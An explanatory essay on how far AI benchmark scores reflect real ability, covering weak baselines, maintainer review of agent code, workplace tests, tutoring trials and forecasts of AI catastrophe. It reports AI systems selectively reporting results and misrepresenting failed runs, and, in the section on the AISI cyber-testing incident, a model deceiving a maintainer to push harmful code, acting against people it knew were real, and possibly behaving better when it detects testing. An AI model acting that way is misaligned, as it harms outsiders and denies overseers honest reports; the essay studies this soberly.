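One success is enough to show that a machine can write a paper that passes a workshop's review, so this is a good defence of the narrow claim. But it is a poor defence of the broader claim to have automated research, because much of a scientist's skill is knowing which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. *Nature*'s editorial on the paper, reprinted in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research- institutions!* (2026), acknowledges that humans helped filter the outputs and reports that the team toned down its original statements about automating the whole process in response to peer review.

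*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test of the system's first version, reports that coding errors prevented five of 12 ideas from running. In another experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout.

An automated research system may also select results without being asked to. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems for four faults, including choosing what to report after seeing the results. They found several failures of varying severity. They want journals to require logs and code with each machine-written paper, because readers can easily miss these faults from the paper alone.

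### Weak rivals

An accurate result can look better than it is because of what researchers compare it with. Nick McGreivy, then a physics student at Princeton, hoped to use AI to simulate plasmas, the hot, electrically charged gases in fusion reactors. Such simulations solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities like pressure and speed change across space and time. He recalls in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* that dozens of papers claimed neural networks could solve these equations faster than standard methods, in some cases a million times faster. When he made the comparison fair, the advantage usually disappeared.

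In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research on using AI to solve equations for fluids. Of the 76 articles they found claiming that AI had beaten a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, one that was easier to beat than it should have been. Some compared a rough AI answer with a very precise standard one, although the standard method also runs faster when it is allowed to be less precise. Others used a standard method far slower than the best available.

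McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and AI kept its advantage in only three. One network went from 1,000 times faster than the standard method to seven times faster. Another went from 24 times faster to ten times slower.

They also found signs that researchers were leaving out bad results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that reported experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Of the 76 articles in which AI appeared to win, 80% gave the comparison of speed or cost in the abstract, compared with 8% of 60 articles about a popular AI technique that is slower than standard methods. McGreivy himself presented only a poster at an obscure conference when that technique failed on his own equations.

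Other researchers disagree about how widely this criticism applies. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI simulations, argued that AI might do better on complex industrial problems. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google had independently reached similar conclusions, moved on to weather forecasting, where AI has beaten a strong competing method. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports that many AI models forecast the weather better than traditional physics-based models, but that the traditional models still forecast extremes better.

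In *The new AI for science is different*, DeWitt objects that the networks McGreivy tested produce the solution directly, whereas a language model can write a new algorithm, which people can then study and perhaps prove reliable. McGreivy limits his argument to special-purpose AI, and the review covers articles only up to April 2023, so the 79% figure does not apply to today's coding agents. But how good those agents look also depends on what they are compared with. The agents METR tested on its own software looked good compared with outside contractors, who were far slower than the code's maintainers.

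### What defeats selection

Researchers can prevent most of this by preregistering a test: publishing the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts before they begin. They then can't drop a bad result or change the comparison unnoticed. Reporting every attempt lets readers work out p instead of seeing only the best of k attempts. Outside testers also help, because they have less to gain from a flattering score and can choose a stronger rival for comparison.

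Outside testing is now routine for the leading models. METR, for example, counts all of a model's attempts at a task, not just the best one. Benchmarks also provide some of the protection of preregistration, since the tasks and the scoring rule are usually fixed before a model is tested. But developers still choose which benchmarks to put in their announcements. If two equally good models are compared on 20 tests, each will score higher on about ten by luck, and its developer can publish just those ten. An index with a fixed list of tests chosen by someone other than the developers prevents this.

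Formal preregistration is still uncommon in AI research. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim urged machine-learning journals and conferences to allow registered reports, which reviewers accept or reject before anyone runs the experiments. Companies rarely publish the failed attempts behind a demonstration or announce the mathematical problems their models couldn't solve. Some researchers have begun to report everything. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes complete, unfiltered runs of an automated research system. The researchers froze the system's instructions for the evaluation.

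## How well do test scores predict performance in real work?

A test with fresh questions, fair marking and a record of every attempt can still be a poor guide to how well a model will do a job. In the two studies that checked this most directly, between half and two-thirds of the AI-written code that passed automatic tests also met reviewers' standards. On open-ended work, even the leading models of November 2026 fall short of what an employer would accept from staff.

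The issue is again construct validity, a term the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955. They argued that people can trust a test when its scores agree with other signs of the same ability. If an employer hires typists by speed and the fastest turn out no better at the job, the test measured speed and little else. SWE-bench measures whether a model can change a program so that certain tests pass, but companies quote the scores as if they showed whether the model can fix software. Researchers can measure how much these two abilities overlap.

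### Why tests favour tidy tasks

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the tasks in most AI benchmarks, like METR's, are self-contained and easy to mark. At work, one task usually depends on others, and finishing it may mean dealing with colleagues or customers. The goal may change halfway through. People may also disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well, which makes human workers hard to assess too.

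Benchmark designers leave all this out mainly because of the cost. A program can mark thousands of attempts overnight by the same standard, while human reviewers have to be paid and often disagree. Long tasks are expensive even before a model attempts them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks so it can measure how long they take. Lee therefore estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, which would cover 160 one-hour tasks. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to work on a task that takes weeks.

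### Would a project's maintainers accept the code?

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge (accept into the project). In March 2026 METR reported a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes were attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each change.

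Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

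The maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. So reviewers' preferences can't explain the whole gap. Overly strict tests don't seem to explain much of it either. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and thought the tests had wrongly rejected a good change on only one task.

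The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the work. METR says it is not claiming a limit on what agents can do, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. All five models are now more than a year old.

In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically checked whether code met reviewers' demands. They collected reviewers' comments on real proposed changes, then used language models to plant bugs in 75 Python projects, pairing each bug with a requirement based on one of the comments. In one of the 303 tasks, a data-handling program silently accepts a type of data it can't save. The agent has to make the program stop with an error message, and the requirement is that the message name the type. One set of tests checks that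 the bug is fixed, and another checks that the requirement is met.

The agents received both the bug report and the requirement in writing.

| Model | Fixed the bug | Fixed the bug and met the requirement | Share of working fixes that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 52.8% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 42.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 39.6% | 35.8% |
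| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 4.3% | 53.6% |

Altogether, 221 of the 644 working fixes (34%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5 met both standards on 52.8% of tasks when He and colleagues stated the requirement, and on 41.3% when they withheld it. Reviewers therefore want some things that the agent hasn't been told about, and that a newcomer to the project wouldn't know either.

The researchers kept a task only if some natural fix would cure the bug but break the requirement. Every task therefore contains a trap, so the 34% doesn't estimate how often agents break the rules in ordinary work. The researchers also ran each model only once on each task. But the traps came from objections that real reviewers had raised, and the agents often fell into them even after reading a warning.

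### Does accepted code need more repairs?

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes merged into popular open-source projects and looked for changes within the next 30 days that repaired faults in them. A language model judged which changes were repairs. When a person rechecked a sample, 90% of the repairs the model had identified were genuine.

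In a smaller set of changes from the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed a repair, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The difference is smaller than that ratio makes it sound, at about 13 extra repairs for every thousand merged changes. The true rates are probably higher for both groups, since the search missed repairs that came late or were made in other files. The work was not assigned at random, so agents may have had easier or harder jobs than people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61% of agents' changes had no recorded human review, which suggests that some of the extra faults got through because nobody checked the changes. The agents dated from December 2024 to July 2025, and 70% of the repairs to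 their work came from the same agent.

Maintainers would reject half of the agents' passing work, yet little of the work that projects merge needs repair. Both can be true because merged changes are the ones that somebody chose to accept. Clumsy code that works can also stay in a program for years without anyone filing a fix.

Tests that accompany a change can be poor evidence too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents wrote to make programs faster. For most of the merged changes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. A slow program still gives the right answers, so such a test can show that the agent broke nothing, but not that the program got faster.

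### Can a model do an employee's tasks?

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, including graphic design, data analysis and the planning of research projects. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of its requirements, and it would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in November, as did the four other models that Hong tested.

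A typical coding test might miss the kind of mistake GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The software had run as instructed, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but it put so much into one chart that nothing in it was clear.

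A model that meets 65% of the requirements may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

Epoch's results can also make progress look slower than it is. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove each task once a model masters it, models will always appear unable to do the job. Hong and colleagues disclosed the removal, so readers can allow for it.

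OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher t hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher then does the task by hand, the expected time is:

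c + (1 − p) × t

If a person checks the agent's work and redoes the task when it fails, delegating saves time on average when the agent's success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task takes without AI. For a three-hour task with a hypothetical checking time of one hour, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time. At March's 23% success rate, delegating would take 3.3 hours on average, longer than doing the task without AI. At October's 46%, it would take 2.6 hours, so an improvement from one poor success rate to another would turn a loss of time into a saving. This is one way a real ability could have almost no economic effect for a while and then a noticeable one.

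OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, which complicates the comparison. The rise overstates the agents' progress if the researchers learned to keep tasks the agents had no chance of completing, and understates it if they started handing over harder work.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can produce freelance work that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which had taken people about 29 hours each on average. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. A very low score on 29-hour projects was expected, because the longest time horizons on METR's software tasks were then only a few hours. Those agents are now more than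 a year out of date, so their score is useful mainly as a baseline for later ones.

### Work that a computer can't mark

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On coding and optimisation, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They also found that models are improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

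The way models are trained may explain this contrast. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can with a proof or a program. Nobody can tell within minutes whether a new line of research was a good choice. Companies have therefore been able to train models hardest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, and scores on such tasks would have improved faster than other abilities even if no answers had leaked.

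The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. These tests are still a narrow basis for conclusions about judgement in general. METR's staff design evaluations for a living and may be hard to impress. The results also need a human baseline, because the maintainers in METR's merge study rejected about a third of the human work they saw. Still, a model that could replace a researcher would have produced at least one design the staff wanted to use.

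### Do people do better with AI's help?

A model may score well on tests of a subject and still be of little use to the person consulting it. Randomised trials can measure directly how much AI helps by comparing the results of people given access to it with those of people without it. Results from three such trials of AI tutors came out in 2026, and they conflict.

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone in teacher-led sessions over eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. That is more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and the stronger pupils gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Khan Academy's exercises produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. *The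 Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) reported that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, which would move a student in the middle of the class down to about the 36th percentile.

How students used the tutors probably explains more of this disagreement than how capable the models were. A stronger model would not have helped the students in Tennessee who didn't open it. At the university, a stronger model might have done more harm if students were using it in place of their own thinking. Bastani and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism in an earlier experiment with GPT-4 at a Turkish high school. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better on practice problems but 17% worse than others on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers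 largely avoided the harm.

So the trials show that a model's exam score can't predict its effect in a classroom, since that effect also depends on the teachers and on whether students make an effort. The results aren't evidence that the models were bad at mathematics.

Written test scores and practical results differ more sharply in laboratory biology. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that summer of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models of the time, while the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

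Those percentages represent four people and five people. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the number from five to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That suggests a benefit but could be chance. When the tasks were pooled, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range from moderate harm to a large benefit.

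The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Models have improved a lot since then, and newer ones may be better at working out from a description or a photograph why an experiment failed, though they still can't supply the manual skill. Without repeating the trial, we can't assume that its result holds for the models of late 2026.

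### Are the abilities shallow, or is real work lagging?

Sceptics can take these gaps as a sign that models have learned little more than how to pass tests. Optimists can reply that performance at work lags behind test scores and will catch up as models improve.

A single comparison of test scores with success at work can't show whether work is following the test with a delay or barely improving. Suppose a test score rises from 40% to 60% to 80% over three years. If success at work rises from 20% to 40% to 60%, it stays 20 points lower but is only a year behind. If it rises from 20% to 21% to 22%, very little of the improvement is carrying over. Both cases look identical in the first year, so only repeated measurements can tell them apart.

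OpenAI's figures are the clearest evidence for a lag, because success on tasks from its own research doubled in seven months. Epoch's experience is also consistent with a lag. When one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his own work to AI in February, the models failed every task. By October, the leading models met 65% of the requirements on a wider set of tasks, and Epoch was partly automating its basic charts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a model can meet most of a task's requirements and still fail it, but together they suggest improvement. In He and colleagues' test, 54% of the working fixes by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, broke the requirement, compared with 30% of those by GPT-5.5.

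METR's merge study has the best comparison of trends in benchmark scores and maintainers' acceptance, because it applied both measures to the same code changes. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose with newer models, but by about 10 percentage points a year less than the benchmark score. The standard error was 5.5 points, so this is weak evidence that real usefulness was growing more slowly. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points with a standard error of 12, which is no evidence either way. The failures also became milder. Much of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 came from changes failing only on code quality instead of failing the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved code quality.

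We can't determine from the time horizon how well test scores predict performance in real work, because a computer scores the tasks it is based on. The trend could be steady even if AI made almost no progress on tasks a computer can't score.

For programming and data analysis, the evidence suggests that performance in real work improves along with test scores, but with a lag. If models had learned only to pass tests, their success on OpenAI's own research tasks should not have doubled. The sceptics have a stronger case for work that depends on judgement. Models do worst there, and good judgement is hard to reward in training, so there is reason to expect slower progress. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on such tasks, but it has to continue for some time before anyone can say how far performance on them lags behind test scores.

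Optimists should also have to name a date. Without one, "It will catch up as models improve" can excuse any failure, much as cold fusion's supporters could always blame the palladium. Ho did better by forecasting that AI would no longer fail all of his tasks by the end of the decade, which will be proved wrong if AI still fails them all in 2030.

### A disagreement about size

If a company reports that its model succeeds on 80% of a test's tasks, and an employer finds that it succeeds on 40% of similar tasks at work, they disagree about how large the ability is, but both figures are far above zero. Cold fusion's critics and supporters disagreed about whether there was any effect. Careful groups that looked for the neutrons found no more than background levels, whereas even the least favorable studies of AI coding find that agents produce a good deal of acceptable work. GPT-5.5 met both standards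 on more than half of the tasks in SWE-Gate, a benchmark designed to expose failures.

The size of AI's benefit can matter as much to a buyer as whether an effect exists matters to a physicist. With the checking times assumed earlier, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would save 84 minutes on a three-hour task, while one that succeeds 40% of the time would save only 12 minutes. A company that budgets for 80% and gets 40% has good reason to feel misled.

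In one of these studies, METR's staff found no useful design among the evaluations that models proposed, so a sceptic can still dispute that models have the ability to design useful evaluations. METR can give the same task to each new model, and a single design that its staff adopt would be enough to show that the ability exists.

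## Do measured capabilities support predictions of catastrophe?

A sceptic can accept that AI works and still reject the forecasts about it. Cold fusion is then a poor comparison. A better one is a technology that worked but arrived much later than its developers had promised.

### Real technologies with missed dates

Hot fusion powers the stars, and its physics is well established. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. There is still no fusion power station. In December 2022 a laboratory in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

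Fusion research also improved impressively before it stalled. Physicists track progress towards a working reactor by multiplying the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. The best result rose roughly ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, then hardly moved for two decades because the next step required a much bigger machine. The governments that agreed in 2006 to build that machine, ITER, expected to switch it on in 2016, but now plan to begin research with it in 2034. METR's time horizons could similarly level off if the next increase became too expensive.

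Self-driving cars are a closer case because they are a form of AI. In 2016 John Zimmer, then president of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would nearly end in big American cities by 2025. Neither prediction came true, but by early 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat.

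These histories are a good reason to doubt predicted dates, but a much weaker reason to think the predicted events will never happen. A catastrophe would still matter if it came fifteen years late. Doubters have also been wrong. Price recalls that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard worked out the principle of the chain reaction. In 2021, forecasters hired by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but the best model scored 50%.

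### What evidence of working systems can prove

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence that AI works should change a sceptic's confidence in each of three hypotheses. "No effect" means AI is like cold fusion and the reported abilities aren't real. "Overblown" means the abilities are real but the forecasts of catastrophe are wrong. "Correct" means the abilities are real and the forecasts are right.

Suppose the sceptic starts with a probability of 50% for no effect, and 40% and 10% for the other two hypotheses. Suppose also that the chance of seeing systems work as well as today's do is 0.001 if there is no effect, and 0.9 under either of the others. The updated probability of each hypothesis is its starting probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products, 0.4505.

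| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |
| Overblown | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 80% |
| Correct | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 20% |

The evidence nearly eliminates "no effect". The 50 percentage points that "no effect" lost go to "overblown" and "correct" in proportion to their starting probabilities. This doubles the probability of "correct", but "overblown" is still four times as probable, as it was at the start, because both predicted working systems equally well.

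The numbers are only illustrative, and a sceptic might find a 10% starting probability too generous. But the evidence would not change the odds between "overblown" and "correct", whatever they were at the start, so two people can agree about every benchmark and still disagree about catastrophe. Someone who began with 25% on each, for example, would end with about 50% on each after seeing the same evidence.

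An observation changes those odds only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. If it is three times as probable under "correct" as under "overblown", the odds against "correct" fall from 4:1 to 4:3, and the probability of "correct" rises from 20% to about 43%.

Several observations could help show whether warnings of AI catastrophe are correct or overblown. Models doing open-ended research well, without people choosing the problems or checking the results, would support the warnings, since most of them assume that AI will take over its own development. A long plateau in capabilities would count against the warnings, as would safeguards that held up against skilled people trying to defeat them. A record of models behaving better as they became more capable would also count against them, provided that the models couldn't tell when someone was testing them.

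Dated forecasts can also help, if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. If no takeover has happened by the end of September 2027, that will count only slightly against the forecast, because "could potentially" allows for that outcome.

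### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in detail that present models are safe. On misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, the company argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the misbehaviour it knows about should do little harm. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misbehaviour that would appear everywhere, and it considers the expected harm from missed misbehaviour low if it would appear only in certain situations. It also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases.

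In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

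The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had the deeper access it used in its November assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

METR judged the risk low because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Both sceptics and people who fear catastrophe can cite this finding, but it barely changes the odds between their views, because both groups would expect models this weak not to cause one. It would have been much better evidence that the fears are overblown if METR had judged the risk low because the safeguards were strong.

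AI's limits also become less reassuring with each new model, and testers are having trouble finding them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it make poor choices on an open-ended research task. Anthropic also raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

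### When a model harmed outsiders during a test

Evidence about how models behave is more useful here than evidence about what they can do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a computer security challenge in a total of 122 runs. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten runs and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the model's 43.

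In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, used deception to seek approval for it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

One fairly innocent explanation is that the model mistook these people for characters in the exercise. It had described them as "personas". In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, but the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

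Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the innocent explanation. On long jobs, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the harmful step, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nobody could be hurt.

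After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it went ahead in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to go ahead, it still did in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently did what they had said would harm real people, though most did so less often than Mythos 5.

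This is a proper experiment with controls, as an earlier paper from the same institute had called for when it compared research on scheming with the chimpanzee studies. It makes simple ignorance a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning" instead, because Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and every argument they classed as clearly invalid was for that conclusion. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

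The results are harder to interpret for newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead, but its written reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain its restraint. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. Better behaviour in a test could therefore mean that a model is safer or better at spotting tests. In March, METR (2026) had raised a similar concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

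The incident is good evidence for one part of the risk claim, that a model may harm people while pursuing a goal, without being told to. It is weak evidence for the rest. One careful maintainer stopped the worst attempt, though AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. A sceptic who holds the "overblown" view could also have expected an agent with its filters off and a very hard task to do something bad. The incident should therefore make the "correct" view more likely, but probably not by much.

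### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed account of how AI could be powerful and the warnings of catastrophe still be wrong. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades without escaping human control. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which is usually slowest. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory, which took decades.

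Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, because people will want proof that it is reliable before they depend on it. For the same reason, they argue, a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would first fail at many smaller jobs, and nobody would give it more power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated the thesis of "AI as Normal Technology" in a September 2025 guide. They use "normal" to mean that many steps lie between a more capable model and its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They don't mean that AI is trivial or predictable. They argue that people therefore have many chances to intervene. They apply this argument even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what a system can do lie outside the system.

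In July 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a direct reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Kokotajlo had put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. The group argued that people were not waiting for institutions to approve AI, since many doctors and lawyers were already consulting chatbots at work. It also doubted that people could keep control of systems far more capable than themselves without first solving alignment.

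In November 2025 the two sides published a list of what they agreed on. Both accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that alignment was unsolved. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether such a system is coming soon and how much warning people would get.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues against the kind of optimism Narayanan and Kapoor express, though without mentioning them. Benton thinks agents smarter than any person may exist within a couple of years, with drives that differ from those of any human overseer. Companies are racing to build systems that improve themselves, and each underinvests in safety because it would lose too much by falling behind. Benton expects much worse incidents than those of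 2026 and writes that "humanity may not survive this transition".

The AISI incident supports Benton on one point, because it exposes a gap in the claim that harms arise at deployment. The models took the harmful actions during a test, in a configuration that nobody could buy, so customers' caution gave no protection. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents working inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the outside world still stopped the attempt.

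Benton is less convincing on how a smarter agent would end humanity. The argument explains why companies might cut corners, but competing companies have sold many faulty products without endangering the species. Extinction would require all three steps of the risk claim: the ability to cause it, harmful action and failed safeguards. If each step has the same probability q, given that the earlier ones have happened, the total probability is q³, so a risk above 10% requires q above 46%.

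People with inside knowledge do give estimates of that size. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The three steps are not independent. An AI capable of killing everyone would probably also be good at evading safeguards, so a high probability for the last step isn't absurd. People could also cause great harm by misusing an AI that always obeyed them, and this worries Franzen more.

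### Does a terrible warning need less evidence?

If nobody can settle these probabilities soon, people have to decide how to treat a warning that may well be wrong. Price's "High stakes/low bar" rule for such cases, drawn from the history of cold fusion, lowers the bar for attention as the possible harm grows.

The reasoning comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued that people are responsible for considering what their mistakes would cost. Emergency doctors admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one real heart attack is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In symbols, if a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when:

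p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a disaster would cost a million units, research that prevented it would cost one, and halting the technology would cost 100,000. The research is worth paying for if the disaster has more than a one-in-a-million chance, while the halt requires more than one in ten. A warning can easily clear one bar and miss the other. (In practice, nobody can be sure that either measure would work, which raises both bars.)

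*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies the rule to AI using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers Feynman surveyed put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough judgement was far more accurate than the official figure.

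Price uses this to answer the complaint that probabilities of AI catastrophe are only opinions. The answer is partial, because the engineers were judging a part they had designed and had seen damaged seals from earlier flights. Price acknowledges that AI researchers have a less direct connection to the machines they fear, which don't exist yet, and that major figures are on both sides.

Critics of the rule object that it would justify taking any alarming claim seriously. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that handing it over seems worthwhile even if the chance of that harm is one in a trillion. Price calls the objection reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster "are very far from tiny".

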